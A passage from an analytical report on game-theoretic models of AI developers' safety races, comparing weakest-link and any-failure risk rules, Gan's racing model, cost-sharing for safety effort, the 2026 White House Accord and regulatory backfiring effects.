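This condition is necessary for stability but not sufficient, because it covers only small steps. With ten developers, π at 0.1, α at 3 and risk proportional to x, the condition allows a common risk of 2.6%. But that level is not stable, because a developer that doubled its own level would raise its chance of winning from 10% to 47% and its expected payoff from −0.016 to −0.007. The table compares Polborn's method with a check of jumps of every size, for two values of α.

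| Developers | α = 3, small steps | α = 3, all jumps | α = 30, small steps | α = 30, all jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 6.1% | 39.2% | 40.5% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 4.7% | 32.0% | 38.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 34.4% |

Risk is still highest with two developers in this example, but adding competitors lowers it less than the original condition suggests. When α is 30, going from two developers to ten lowers the risk by 7 percentage points instead of 21.

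The limit on π also matters, because the pressure is the same with two developers as with three at π = 1, and greater with three above 1. Polborn considers values above 1 implausible, because a developer with a π of 1 would accept a coin toss between winning the prize and a catastrophe instead of losing safely. This limit seems right for money, but it is less obvious for a leader who thinks a rival's victory would itself be terrible. Someone who rates winning at 100, losing at 20 and a catastrophe at 0 has a π of 4, because winning is 80 better than losing and a catastrophe is only 20 worse. The pressure on such a leader is 14% higher with two rivals than with one.

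The comparison also holds the highest π fixed as the number of developers grows, but newcomers may be more eager than existing firms. When α is 3, two developers with a π of 0.05 would have a lowest stable risk of 3.5%. A third developer raises that risk if its π is above about 0.056. This is another form of Varian's point about larger groups.

Laboratory experiments raise a more serious doubt about Polborn's claim, which concerns the best equilibrium for each number of developers. Large groups of students almost always ended up in the worst equilibrium, while fixed pairs usually found the best. If developers behave like the students, the best equilibrium for ten developers could be safer than the best for two but much harder to reach. Nobody seems to have run the experiment with a prize for carelessness, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger. In models where every developer adds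 to the risk, more developers create more danger, which is the opposite of Polborn's result.

### What the model leaves out

In Polborn's model, the only drawback of restraint is its effect on the contest, whereas real safety work also takes researchers, computing power and time. Polborn discusses only a related case, in which loosening restraint costs money, as it would if x stood for investment in the dangerous technology. Developers with similar values of π would still choose the same level, but a much less eager one might stay below the rest, and a high enough cost would keep developers from reaching maximum recklessness.

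When firms must divide the same resources between safety and speed, increasing the number of firms can have the opposite effect. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Polborn, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Wioletta Dziuda, splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed and raises the risk that the winning system causes a catastrophe. This later model also replaces the weakest-link rule with one in which only the first firm to succeed matters, so the two papers don't directly contradict each other.

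The 2025 model also assumes that developers are equally capable and differ only in their restrictions. If one of two developers would instead win nine times in ten when both allow the same independence, the lowest stable risk falls from 6.7% to 3.4% (with π at 0.1 and α at 3), so a close race is more dangerous in this model than an uneven one. The leader has little left to gain by relaxing its restrictions, and the weaker developer would have to take a large extra risk to catch up. The weaker developer now determines which risk levels are stable, even though both value the prize equally.

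Both the minimum-effort game and Polborn's model predict that developers will end up equally careful, but so far they have not. For example, their refusal rates in the biology test differ widely. Developers may still be adjusting, or strict refusals may lose them too little business to matter. They may also value care for reasons these models leave out, including their reputation with customers and their staff's convictions. If those reasons are strong enough, A may stay at 1% for years while C remains at 6%, and a forecast that A will soon relax would be wrong even if the weakest-link rule describes the danger correctly.

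## Predicting behaviour when every developer adds to the risk

Under the any-failure rule, A's safeguards lower the total risk even if C stays careless, so A has a selfish reason to keep them. That reason is weaker when the other developers are dangerous, because a catastrophe at one of them would ruin A anyway. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) worked out how this affects firms' choices, using airlines deciding whether to screen luggage for bombs as their main example.

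### Protection that depends on others

An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still take on a bomb in a bag from a connecting flight, as happened with Pan Am flight 103, which exploded over Lockerbie in 1988. In the model, two firms each choose whether to pay c for protection. An unprotected firm causes itself a loss L with probability p and causes the other firm the same loss with probability q. Protection removes both risks but cannot stop a loss that starts at the other firm.

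Kunreuther and Heal set p at 20%, q at 10%, L at 1,000 and c at 185. These values give each firm the following expected costs.

| Firm's own choice | Other firm protects itself | Other firm does not |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | 185 | 285 |
| Do not protect | 200 | 280 |

If the other firm protects itself, paying 185 for protection reduces a firm's expected loss by 200. If the other firm doesn't, the same payment reduces it by only 180, because a firm can lose everything only once, and in a tenth of the cases where protection would prevent its own failure, the other firm's failure causes the loss anyway.

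A firm therefore protects itself whatever the other does if c is below p(1 − q)L, here 180, and never does so if c is above pL, here 200. Between these limits there are two Nash equilibria, one in which both firms protect themselves and one in which neither does. As in the minimum-effort game, each firm will protect itself if it expects the other to do the same. A fine of slightly more than 5 for going unprotected would make protection the better choice even for a firm that expected the other to go unprotected. Only one firm would have to face the fine, because the other would then protect itself too.

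If the cost of protection rises to 250, neither firm would protect itself even if it were certain that the other would, although each would be 30 better off if both did. This is the collective action problem described at the start of the report.

The effect of adding firms depends on how the harm spreads. With ten airlines and the same p, q and L, a firm that expects no one else to screen bags will still pay up to 180.9. A bomb destroys only one plane, and it is less likely to reach any particular airline when there are many. A catastrophe that harms everyone is more like a computer virus, which can damage every computer on a network. With ten computers, the most an owner would pay falls to about 77, and it approaches zero as the network grows.

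However, when the risks are as low as those of A, B and C, the others' behaviour hardly matters. Removing B's 2% risk lowers the total by 1.86 percentage points if C stays at 6%, and by 1.98 points if C becomes completely safe. If all three risks were ten times as high, the figures would be 7.2 and 18 points. The 1.86 points are B's leave-one-out share, which a selfish developer would consult before spending money on safety.

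### How one firm can tip the rest

*You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extended the model to firms with different risks. In one example, three computers share a network, a virus costs each owner 1,000, and protection costs 85. Computers 1 and 2 each have a 10% chance of catching a virus and spreading it to the others, while computer 3 has a 50% chance. While no other computer is protected, protecting computer 1 or 2 is worth only 45 to its owner. Once computer 3 is protected, protecting computer 1 or 2 is worth 90, so both owners buy protection.

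Heal and Kunreuther call this tipping. Protection can also spread one owner at a time. If it costs the first owner 85 and the second 95, then protecting computer 3 makes protection worth buying only for the first. Once the first owner buys it, the second faces no danger from the others, so protection is worth the full 100 to the second owner, who buys it too.

If a failure at one firm is equally dangerous to all the others, the smallest group that can tip the rest consists of the firms that impose the most risk on others. Among our three developers, that would be C. But if a catastrophe would cost B $100 billion, removing B's risk would be worth $1.86 billion to B before C became safe and $1.98 billion afterwards. C becoming safe would therefore change B's decision only if removing B's risk cost between those two amounts. Tipping is realistic when the danger is already high, or when a developer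 has other reasons to copy a rival.

Firms could also pay for one another's protection. Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan (2022), in *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks*, use cooperative game theory to study how firms in a network might share these costs. When firms know only their own costs, all of them have a clear incentive to join the arrangement. When costs and precautions are public, no division of the costs may keep everyone in, because a firm that sees others will protect themselves can drop out and let them pay. Firms in the model can also block risks that come from partners, which AI developers cannot do if the catastrophe is global.

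### Counting one loss out of three

Even a developer that fully accounts for its own losses will do too little to reduce risk, because it ignores everyone else's losses. In the previous section's example, a catastrophe would cost each developer $100 billion, and cutting its own risk by a hundredth costs A $10 million, B $20 million and C $60 million.

Suppose the risks add up. When A's risk is 1%, cutting it by a hundredth saves A an expected $10 million, which just covers the cost. A therefore stops at 1%, B at 2% and C at 6%, whatever the others do. This makes the running example an equilibrium, though it was not one under the weakest-link rule. Under the any-failure rule, the developers would stop at slightly higher levels, about 1.1%, 2.2% and 6.2%. The additive model is one possible explanation for why real developers differ in how careful they are.

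When one developer cuts its risk, each of the other two benefits as much as it does. If the three decided together, they would count all three benefits and keep cutting until A's risk was 0.33%, B's 0.67% and C's 2%, for a total of 3% instead of 9%. Deciding alone, each developer counts only a third of the loss that its risk imposes on the group, so it stops at three times the risk that would be best for the group.

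### A race with a prize for arriving early

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds a commercial race to this problem. The labs pass through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A lab that puts more into capability research reaches the end of the period earlier.

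Gan measures danger as hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has occurred yet. Each lab's hazard accumulates over the period to a total Hᵢ, and the probability of catastrophe is:

P = 1 − e^−(H₁ + H₂ + … + H_N)

This is the any-failure rule in another form, because adding hazards is equivalent to multiplying chances of safety. A, B and C have hazards of 0.0101, 0.0202 and 0.0619, which sum to 0.0921 and again give a risk of 8.80%.

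A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. If there is none, every lab keeps a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize, Π, for commercial leadership. Lab i's expected payoff is:

Uᵢ = e^−(H₁ + … + H_N) × e^(−rTᵢ) × (B + Πwᵢ)

Here Tᵢ is the month in which the lab arrives, r is the monthly discount rate (how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later), and wᵢ is the lab's chance of winning the prize:

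wᵢ = e^(−κTᵢ) / (e^(−κT₁) + … + e^(−κT_N))

The constant κ sets how much an early arrival helps. If κ is zero, the winner is random regardless of when each lab arrives, and if κ is very large, the first lab to arrive almost always wins. In Gan's main scenario κ is 0.075, so a lab that arrives a year ahead of two rivals that arrive together wins 55% of the time instead of a third.

### When a lab accepts another month of delay

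Let V be the fall in total hazard if every lab arrived one month later. If only one of N equal labs slows down, the hazard falls by V/N, because the others continue as before. The lab accepts the delay if this is at least what it loses by waiting:

V/N ≥ r + κπ(N − 1)/N

The term π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, Π/(Π + NB). Multiplying by N gives Gan's condition:

V ≥ Nr + κπ(N − 1)

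With three labs, r at 0.25% and π at one half, the right-hand side is 8.3%. Discounting and the lab's neglect of its rivals' losses contribute 0.75 percentage points, and the contest contributes 7.5. In the racing scenario, where the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a one-month delay by one lab would raise everyone's chance of survival from 25% to about 25.7%. That would raise the lab's expected payoff by roughly 2.75%, but discounting would lower it by 0.25% and the poorer odds of winning would lower it by 2.5%, so the lab gains nothing by waiting.

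If a common rule slows every lab equally, the hazard falls by the full V and no lab's chance of winning changes, so the labs as a group gain from a month's delay whenever V is at least 0.25%. A lab deciding alone demands a reduction 33 times as large. Gan says such a lab counts only one Nth of the hazard it adds, because it considers the danger to its own business but not to the other N − 1 businesses of equal value. Gan calls this the hazard externality.

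Delay helps in this model only because safety research continues in the meantime. A year of research cuts the hazard at every later stage by 64%. Delay also leaves the labs running dangerous systems for longer. At the racing speed, one more month of delay removes 10.8 percentage points of hazard through extra knowledge and adds 2.6 through longer exposure. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add danger, and even a common rule would not slow them down.

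### What the scenario implies

| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, no reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The top row lists assumptions. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals that offers these figures only "for the sake of example". Gan assumes that racing labs devote half their computing power to capability research, then chooses the κ that makes this an equilibrium. The model can therefore be used to calculate how strongly the market would have to reward speed for labs to race this fast, and how much safer labs would be under other incentives,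 but not to predict whether they will race this fast.

The common rule looks extreme, partly because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. After 69 months the labs would have nearly 3,000 times as much as at the start, so even a tiny share of it would be a lot of computing power. The model leaves out foreign rivals, which would make such a long delay harder to sustain, and losses to everyone except the labs, which would justify going even slower.

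Gan repeats the analysis assuming the race has a 25% chance of causing catastrophe. The common rule then lowers that chance to 3.8%. That is still a large reduction, but it is 21 percentage points instead of 69. A racing lab demands a hazard reduction of 1.7% for each month of delay, instead of 8.3%.

Safer technology also leads the labs to go faster. If safety research produced knowledge 25% faster, the risk in the main scenario would fall from 75% to 63% at the labs' original speed. But the labs would raise their research share from 50% to 61%, so the risk would fall only to 66%, and about a quarter of the gain would be lost.

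Complete openness would have the same effect as the common rule. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, because each lab's research would advance all of them. Each lab would then weigh the whole hazard against its own gain from arriving sooner. Gan acknowledges that real releases come late and omit some research, and that published findings also reach foreign competitors.

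### What one careful lab achieves

If one of the three racing labs cuts its capability research to 0.06% and the other two are free to choose their own levels, they cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. Based on Gan's unrounded figures, that reduction in risk is 27% of what the common rule would achieve.

Most of that gain doesn't depend on the rivals' response. If they had kept racing at full speed, the risk would still have fallen to 61%, because one of three sources of danger had almost disappeared. Removing a third of the hazard removes only a fifth of the avoidable risk, because the other two labs would probably have caused a catastrophe anyway. In the 25% scenario, the same restraint would achieve 31% of the common rule's gain even if the rivals didn't react.

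The weakest-link rule gives a very different result. If three labs each carried a 75% risk and their failures overlapped completely, the total would stay at 75% even if one lab held back. In Gan's model, a lone pause is inefficient but still quite useful, and the difference comes entirely from how the risks combine.

Gan shows that, for small changes from an equal race, rivals slow down in response if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2) and speed up if it is smaller. With two labs, they always slow down. With three, they slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times B. In the main scenario it is worth exactly three times B, so a small change produces no response.

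The two rules also differ in what an agreement needs to last. Under the weakest-link rule without a prize, a developer wants to match its partners' care if it trusts them to stay careful. In Gan's model, a lab that trusted its rivals to follow the common rule would still gain by speeding up, so the labs would need enforcement as well as trust. Voluntary promises that don't limit speed, such as the White House Accord of September 2026, would not change their choice.

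### Dividing the danger between two causes

Racing adds 69 percentage points to the risk under the common rule. The contest for the prize and the hazard externality create this gap, and Gan calculates the risk with each force on its own.

| Forces at work | Probability of catastrophe | Points above the common rule |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6% | 0 |
| Hazard externality only | 12% | 6 |
| Contest only | 33% | 27 |
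| Both | 75% | 69 |

Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If the hazard externality is removed first, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because each force strengthens the other. A lab that counts a third of the harm it causes is three times as responsive to any private reward for speed, including the prize.

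Averaging the two orders assigns 65% of the gap to the contest and 35% to the externality. This average is a Shapley value, and the table is its characteristic function. The contest alone adds 27 points and the externality alone adds 6. The other 36 appear only when both are present, so the average splits them equally between the two. The attack that needs both A's and C's models has the same structure. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) recommends this averaging to economists whose results depend on the order in which they remove the inputs.

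The players in this game are causes rather than developers. Dividing the same 69 points among the three labs would give each 23, because the labs are identical. A regulator could use these equal shares to decide what each lab should pay, but not to learn why the labs race. The 65% describes the incentives and doesn't measure any lab's responsibility.

The contest's 65% share also depends on how dangerous the race is. In the 25% scenario, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap if it is removed first and 20% if it is removed second. Its average share is therefore 44%, which makes the externality the larger cause. Below a risk of about 11.8%, discounting and the externality would push the labs past the assumed speed on their own, and the contest would explain none of the gap. Someone who thinks a full-speed race carries a 10% risk therefore can't use Gan's figures to argue that the contest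 is the main problem.

### Whether more developers make the race worse

In Polborn's weakest-link model, which includes a prize for loosening restraint, risk is highest with two competitors. In Gan's scenario, risk instead rises from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Part of this increase comes from an assumption about how dangerous each lab is.

Gan's main version of the model holds the total hazard at a given speed fixed, however many labs there are. When a fourth lab joins, each of the other three becomes less dangerous and so has less reason to slow down. Gan uses this assumption to isolate the effect on incentives, but it is hard to see why a new competitor would make the existing systems safer. In an alternative version, each lab's hazard stays the same and the newcomer adds its own. The table shows the fall in hazard that a lab requires to accept another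 month of delay, with Π fixed at three times B.

| Number of labs | Total hazard fixed | Hazard per lab fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 7.5% |

In the alternative version, labs become slightly more willing to wait once there are more than three, because each has a smaller chance of winning the prize. Developers in Polborn's model become more cautious in a crowded contest for the same reason. Yet in Gan's examples with one to five labs, the total risk still rises with every newcomer, because each one is another source of hazard. In Polborn's model, a newcomer adds to the total risk only if it takes more risk than everyone else.

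The disagreement is therefore mostly about the combination rule. Crowding can also do harm under other rules. In the winner-takes-all model of *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms above a critical market size keep racing even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

### Whether a greater danger slows the race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that a larger shared danger need not make developers more cautious. In its model, two players race to deploy a system that gives the winner nearly everything, and a catastrophe would hurt both equally, whoever caused it. When a player compares going first with going second, the harm from a catastrophe appears on both sides and cancels out. Only the prize affects the choice, so the players race however terrible the catastrophe would be.

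This result depends on the rival deploying anyway, so that a player who waits loses the prize without making the world safer. Polborn's developers reason the same way when they relax to the level of the least restrained developer. Gan's labs reason differently because each adds a hazard that would otherwise be absent, so even a lab that counts only a third of the harm has some reason to slow down.

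Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Tan. In their model, two firms watch each other's progress and can speed up or pause at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. A catastrophe becomes possible when the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is low enough, both firms race. At intermediate levels, racing and restraint are both equilibria. If the danger is high enough, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can hold back without a rule or regulator.

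In this model, the leading firm alone sets the level of risk, so its pause protects it in a way that one lab's pause in Gan's model cannot. It can also resume as soon as its rival catches up, whereas Gan's labs choose one speed for the whole period. A firm therefore gives up less by pausing and reduces the risk more, and the firms take much more of the danger into account.

Secrecy makes this restraint harder to sustain. If a firm can hide its most capable models for a time, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. But openness can also weaken precautions. In Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan's cost-sharing model, a firm that can see others' precautions may stop paying for its own. A developer that sees a rival pause could pause too or try to get ahead, depending on how quickly the rival could start again.

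## Deciding where scarce safety effort should go

A government or industry fund with a limited budget needs to know how much risk its next unit of effort would remove. The shares don't measure this, because they describe the risk that exists now. C may therefore not be the best place to spend money on safety, even though it has the largest share of the risk in almost every division so far.

### Risk removed per unit of effort

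The answer depends on two numbers. One is rᵢ, the points of developer i's own risk that a unit of effort removes. The other is how far the total falls when that developer's risk falls by one point, written ∂R/∂pᵢ. The return on a unit of effort is their product:

Return = rᵢ × ∂R/∂pᵢ

Under the weakest-link rule, ∂R/∂pᵢ is 1 for the riskiest developer and 0 for everyone else. Under the any-failure rule, it is the chance that no other developer fails during the year, which is 0.92 for A, 0.93 for B and 0.97 for C.

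Suppose a unit of effort removes one point of risk at A or B but only a quarter of a point at C, perhaps because C's system is harder to secure or its managers resist advice.

| Developer | Shapley share (any-failure) | Own risk removed per unit | Fall in total, weakest-link | Fall in total, any-failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.92 |
| B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.93 |
| C | 5.91 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

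With three units to spend, a funder could cut C's risk from 6% to 5.25%, which would lower the total by 0.75 points under the weakest-link rule and 0.73 points under the any-failure rule. The same three units could instead eliminate the risks of A and B, which would lower the total by 2.80 points under the any-failure rule but not at all under the weakest-link rule. If failures are independent, spending on C therefore reduces the total risk least, even though C accounts for two thirds of it.

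Spending on C is the safer choice because it reduces risk by about the same amount under either rule. But a funder who wants the largest expected fall in risk should choose C only if they are more than about 73% sure that failures overlap completely rather than not at all. In the earlier case of partial overlap, where a hidden flaw could make all three developers fail, spending on A and B still reduces risk more, by 1.32 points compared with 0.74 for C.

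This calculation needs less information than a Shapley value. It starts from current conditions, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a baseline or estimate the risk of every coalition. But the analyst does have to know how much safety effort at each developer reduces risk, which may be just as hard to find out.

Returns also change as the money is spent. Under the weakest-link rule, C's risk falls to B's 2% after 16 units. From then on, removing each point of risk costs four units at C and one at B, so the return falls from 0.25 points per unit to 0.20. Below 1%, A has to reduce its risk as well, and the return falls to 0.17. In practice, the last part of any developer's risk is probably the hardest to remove, so a funder should switch to another use of the money once it offers a higher return.

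Safety effort is sometimes equally useful at every developer. In the earlier example with costs, each developer must spend $10 million to remove a hundredth of a percentage point of risk. If the risks add up, a dollar reduces total risk by the same amount at all three, although C carries two thirds of that risk.

### Help, standards, research and limits on speed

**Helping the least careful developer** works best under the weakest-link rule, and that developer's competitors may have good reason to pay for it. In the example with costs, cutting C's 6% risk by a hundredth costs $60 million and saves each of the three developers $60 million in expected losses. A and B would both gain even if they split the full cost between them. But C might take the help and cut its own safety budget. If developers come to expect such help, they also have less reason to be careful.

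**A minimum standard** puts the burden on C instead. A law that capped every developer's risk at 5.25% would achieve the same as three units of help, and would also stop A and B from relaxing to C's level. But a uniform cap demands effort even where it removes little risk. Under a charge of two units for each point of risk, A and B would eliminate their risks, because they can remove a point for one unit. C needs four units to remove a point, so it would pay the charge and stay at 6%. The charge lowers the any-failure total by 2.80 points but doesn't change the weakest-link total. A regulator should therefore prefer a charge if it thinks failures are independent, and a cap if it thinks they overlap. Both policies require measuring each developer's risk, which nobody can yet do reliably.

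**Safety research shared by all** lowers the total under both rules, as long as the careless developer adopts the results. If it cut every developer's risk by a tenth, the total would fall by 0.60 points under the weakest-link rule and by 0.86 under the any-failure rule. Three units of research would have to cut everyone's risk by more than an eighth to beat three units of help for C under the weakest-link rule, and by about a third to match eliminating A's and B's risks under the any-failure rule. Research can also target weaknesses that developers share. Repairing the hidden flaw in the partial-overlap example would lower the total by 0.75 points, whichever developer found the repair.

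**Common limits on speed** can't be assessed with the running example, where risk doesn't depend on how fast anyone works. Gan's racing model does link risk to speed, so it can be used to compare such limits with extra safety work. The table shows what happens when each change applies to all three labs.

| Change | Computing power for capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
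| None | 50% | 75% |
| Safety research gets 10% of computing power instead of 5% | 59% | 68% |
| Safety research gets 25% | 75% | 54% |
| Safety research produces knowledge twice as fast | 95% | 44% |
| Rule sets capability research at 10% | 10% | 52% |
| Rule sets capability research at 5% | 5% | 40% |
| Rule sets capability research at 0.06% | 0.06% | 6% |

The labs again offset part of the benefit of safety work by racing faster. If safety research produced knowledge twice as fast and the labs kept their original speed, the risk would fall to 32% instead of 44%. Across the improvements Gan tested, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk.

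The model probably exaggerates this response. Labs that devote 25% of their computing power to safety and 75% to capabilities have none left to serve customers. The labs in Gan's model accept this because their payoffs exclude revenue from services, but real companies need that revenue.

Limits on speed have drawbacks that the table omits. By Gan's formulas, the 10% limit would lengthen the takeoff period from 18 months to about 28, which would delay the benefits of better AI for everyone. Somebody would also have to monitor computing power to enforce the limit.

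Companies that agree on a limit among themselves also face legal trouble. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over AI companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). US officials weigh the benefits of some joint research and standard-setting against the harm to competition. Gan thinks they could distinguish limits on research speed from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

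### The White House Accord

The most prominent attempt at a common standard is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of protection:

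1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies objects that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. Nobody can show that a company has broken such a promise. The accord also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so outsiders may be unable to compare the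 companies' audits.

The companies have since agreed on dates with the White House, which makes their promises easier to check. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. The public will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but it will be harder to tell whether the auditor found anything, because the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results.

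None of the four layers sets a level of risk. If C signed, it could hire an auditor to confirm that its controls were working as designed and still have a 6% risk. The accord might still discourage A and B from becoming less careful, which would have some value under the any-failure rule.

The accord also covers only six American companies. The model that refused the fewest dangerous requests in Marshall and colleagues' biology test came from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that did not sign. Better safeguards at the six signatories may therefore do little to prevent misuse.

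Gan thinks the accord will not slow the race, because each lab can still choose its speed and gains as much as before from going faster. At most, the audits could lead labs to do more or better safety research. Even if the audits raised every lab's safety share to 25%, the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would bring it down to 4%. A law that made the four layers compulsory would also leave labs free to choose their speed.

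This conclusion follows almost directly from how Gan built the model. In the model, an audit can't delay a release or reveal a danger that changes a lab's plans, though real audits might do both. Gan acknowledges that the model doesn't measure how well monitoring and oversight work. The model supports the narrower claim that the accord doesn't change the commercial reward for speed.

Experience gives little reason to rely on pledges alone. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, observes that the accord closely resembles one that President Biden reached with many of the same companies in 2023. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge, told Sanger that its drafters already knew voluntary promises would not be enough. Some states have gone further. Crowell & Moring report that Illinois requires safety audits and that California has created a process for validating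 AI auditors, while Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the accord's principles.

### Rules that make products less safe

Compulsory standards can also fail if they apply to the wrong companies. For many AI products, a developer builds a general-purpose model and a specialist firm adapts it for a use such as summarising doctors' notes. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak rule on the specialist alone can make the final product less safe than no rule would.

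In the simplest version of their model, the two firms first agree how to split the revenue. The developer then raises the product's safety from zero to β₀, and the specialist raises it further to β₁. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue equals β₁. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If δ is the developer's share of the revenue, the profits are:

Developer: δβ₁ − β₀²

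Specialist: (1 − δ)β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)²

With an equal split and no regulation, each firm adds 0.25. The product reaches a safety level of 0.50, and each firm earns 0.1875.

Suppose a regulator now requires the specialist to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.49. If the developer invests nothing, the specialist can still make a profit of 0.005 by doing all the work itself, so it complies. The developer's costs disappear, and its profit rises to 0.245. The product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49, and the specialist loses nearly all its earlier profit.

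A lower standard can do more damage. With an equal split, a minimum of 0.38 leads the developer to stop investing too, and the product's safety falls to 0.38. If the minimum is below 0.375, the developer prefers to keep investing and the rule changes nothing. Standards slightly above 0.50 raise safety because the firms have to exceed the level they would have chosen. A rule that looks harmless because companies already meet it can therefore reduce safety.

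In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares this with food safety. If restaurants must inspect every ingredient and their suppliers have no duties, the suppliers can relax their own checks.

The remedy is to regulate both firms. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, safety doubles and each firm earns 0.25, more than it did without any rule. The firms couldn't reach these levels through promises alone, because once the developer had invested 0.5, the specialist could raise its earnings to 0.3125 by stopping at 0.75. A rule on both firms makes the promises credible, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

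A later model does not find the backfiring effect. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers one developer that supplies several competing firms, all of which can collect data to train the model to be safer. If the developer collects n units of data and a firm collects k, the firm's safety training amounts to:

k + nᵖ, where p is between 0 and 1

The exponent reflects that the developer's data fit the firm's task less well than the firm's own data. Each firm has a target for this total and collects whatever the developer has not supplied. A standard above the target makes the firms do more, and the developer does at least as much as before, while a standard below the target changes nothing.

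Tsoy attributes the difference to the fact that Laufer and colleagues' model simplifies costs and does not directly represent competition and bargaining. The order of events probably also matters. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the firms split the revenue before anyone invests, so the developer keeps its share even if it then invests nothing. In Tsoy's, the developer invests first and negotiates its fees afterwards, so a less safe AI model brings in less money. Regulators could therefore check whether contracts let developers charge more for safer models.

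Tsoy's model also shows that a subsidy's effect on safety depends on who receives it. Suppose the firms' target is 100, and the developer's data are worth 30 of that. If a subsidy raises the developer's contribution to 50, each firm cuts its own from 70 to 50, and the total stays at 100. The subsidy saves the firms money but adds no safety. A subsidy to the firms would raise their target. If the developer already supplies so much that the firms add nothing, only a subsidy to the developer raises safety.

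Without help, the developer may invest less than would be best even for the industry itself. Its work benefits every firm it supplies, but it negotiates with each separately and recovers only part of that benefit. The firms would be willing to pay for more investment if they could act together.

Both models describe harms that customers or regulators punish while the companies stay in business. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risk. For developers like A, B and C, the models are mainly a warning that a rule on one company can change how much safety effort another company makes.

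### Who should pay

Safety effort can go to the developers where it does the most good even if others pay for it. If failures are independent, the three units should go to A and B, but a fund that charged developers by Shapley share would collect two of the three units from C. The fund could then allocate effort efficiently while charging developers according to their responsibility, provided that C agrees to pay or has no choice.

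Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan's game shows when firms would agree to share the cost of protecting against dangers that spread between business partners, such as data breaches. A firm can secure its own operations and can also check what it receives from partners it does not trust. An unsecured firm faces an expected loss.

Suppose A, B and C exchange software, so a break-in at one can spread to the others. A and B would each have to spend $4 million to secure their own systems, and C would have to spend $12 million. Checking software costs a recipient $5 million if it comes from C and $2 million if it comes from A or B. The expected loss from remaining unsecured is $30 million each for A and B, and $10 million for C. If firms assume the worst about everyone outside their group, the characteristic function is as follows.

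| Coalition | Cheapest plan | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| A or B alone | Secure itself and check both partners | 11 |
| C alone | Stay unsecured and accept the loss | 10 |
| A and B | Secure both and check C's software twice | 18 |
| C with either A or B | Secure both and check the third firm's software twice | 20 |
| All three | Secure all three and check nothing | 20 |

Cooperation lowers the firms' total costs from $32 million to $20 million and secures all three, whereas C would remain unsecured if they acted separately. Under the Shapley value, A and B each pay $6.5 million and C pays $7 million. C spends $12 million on its own security, so A and B together in effect give it $5 million. All three firms are better off than they would be alone, and no pair could do better by leaving.

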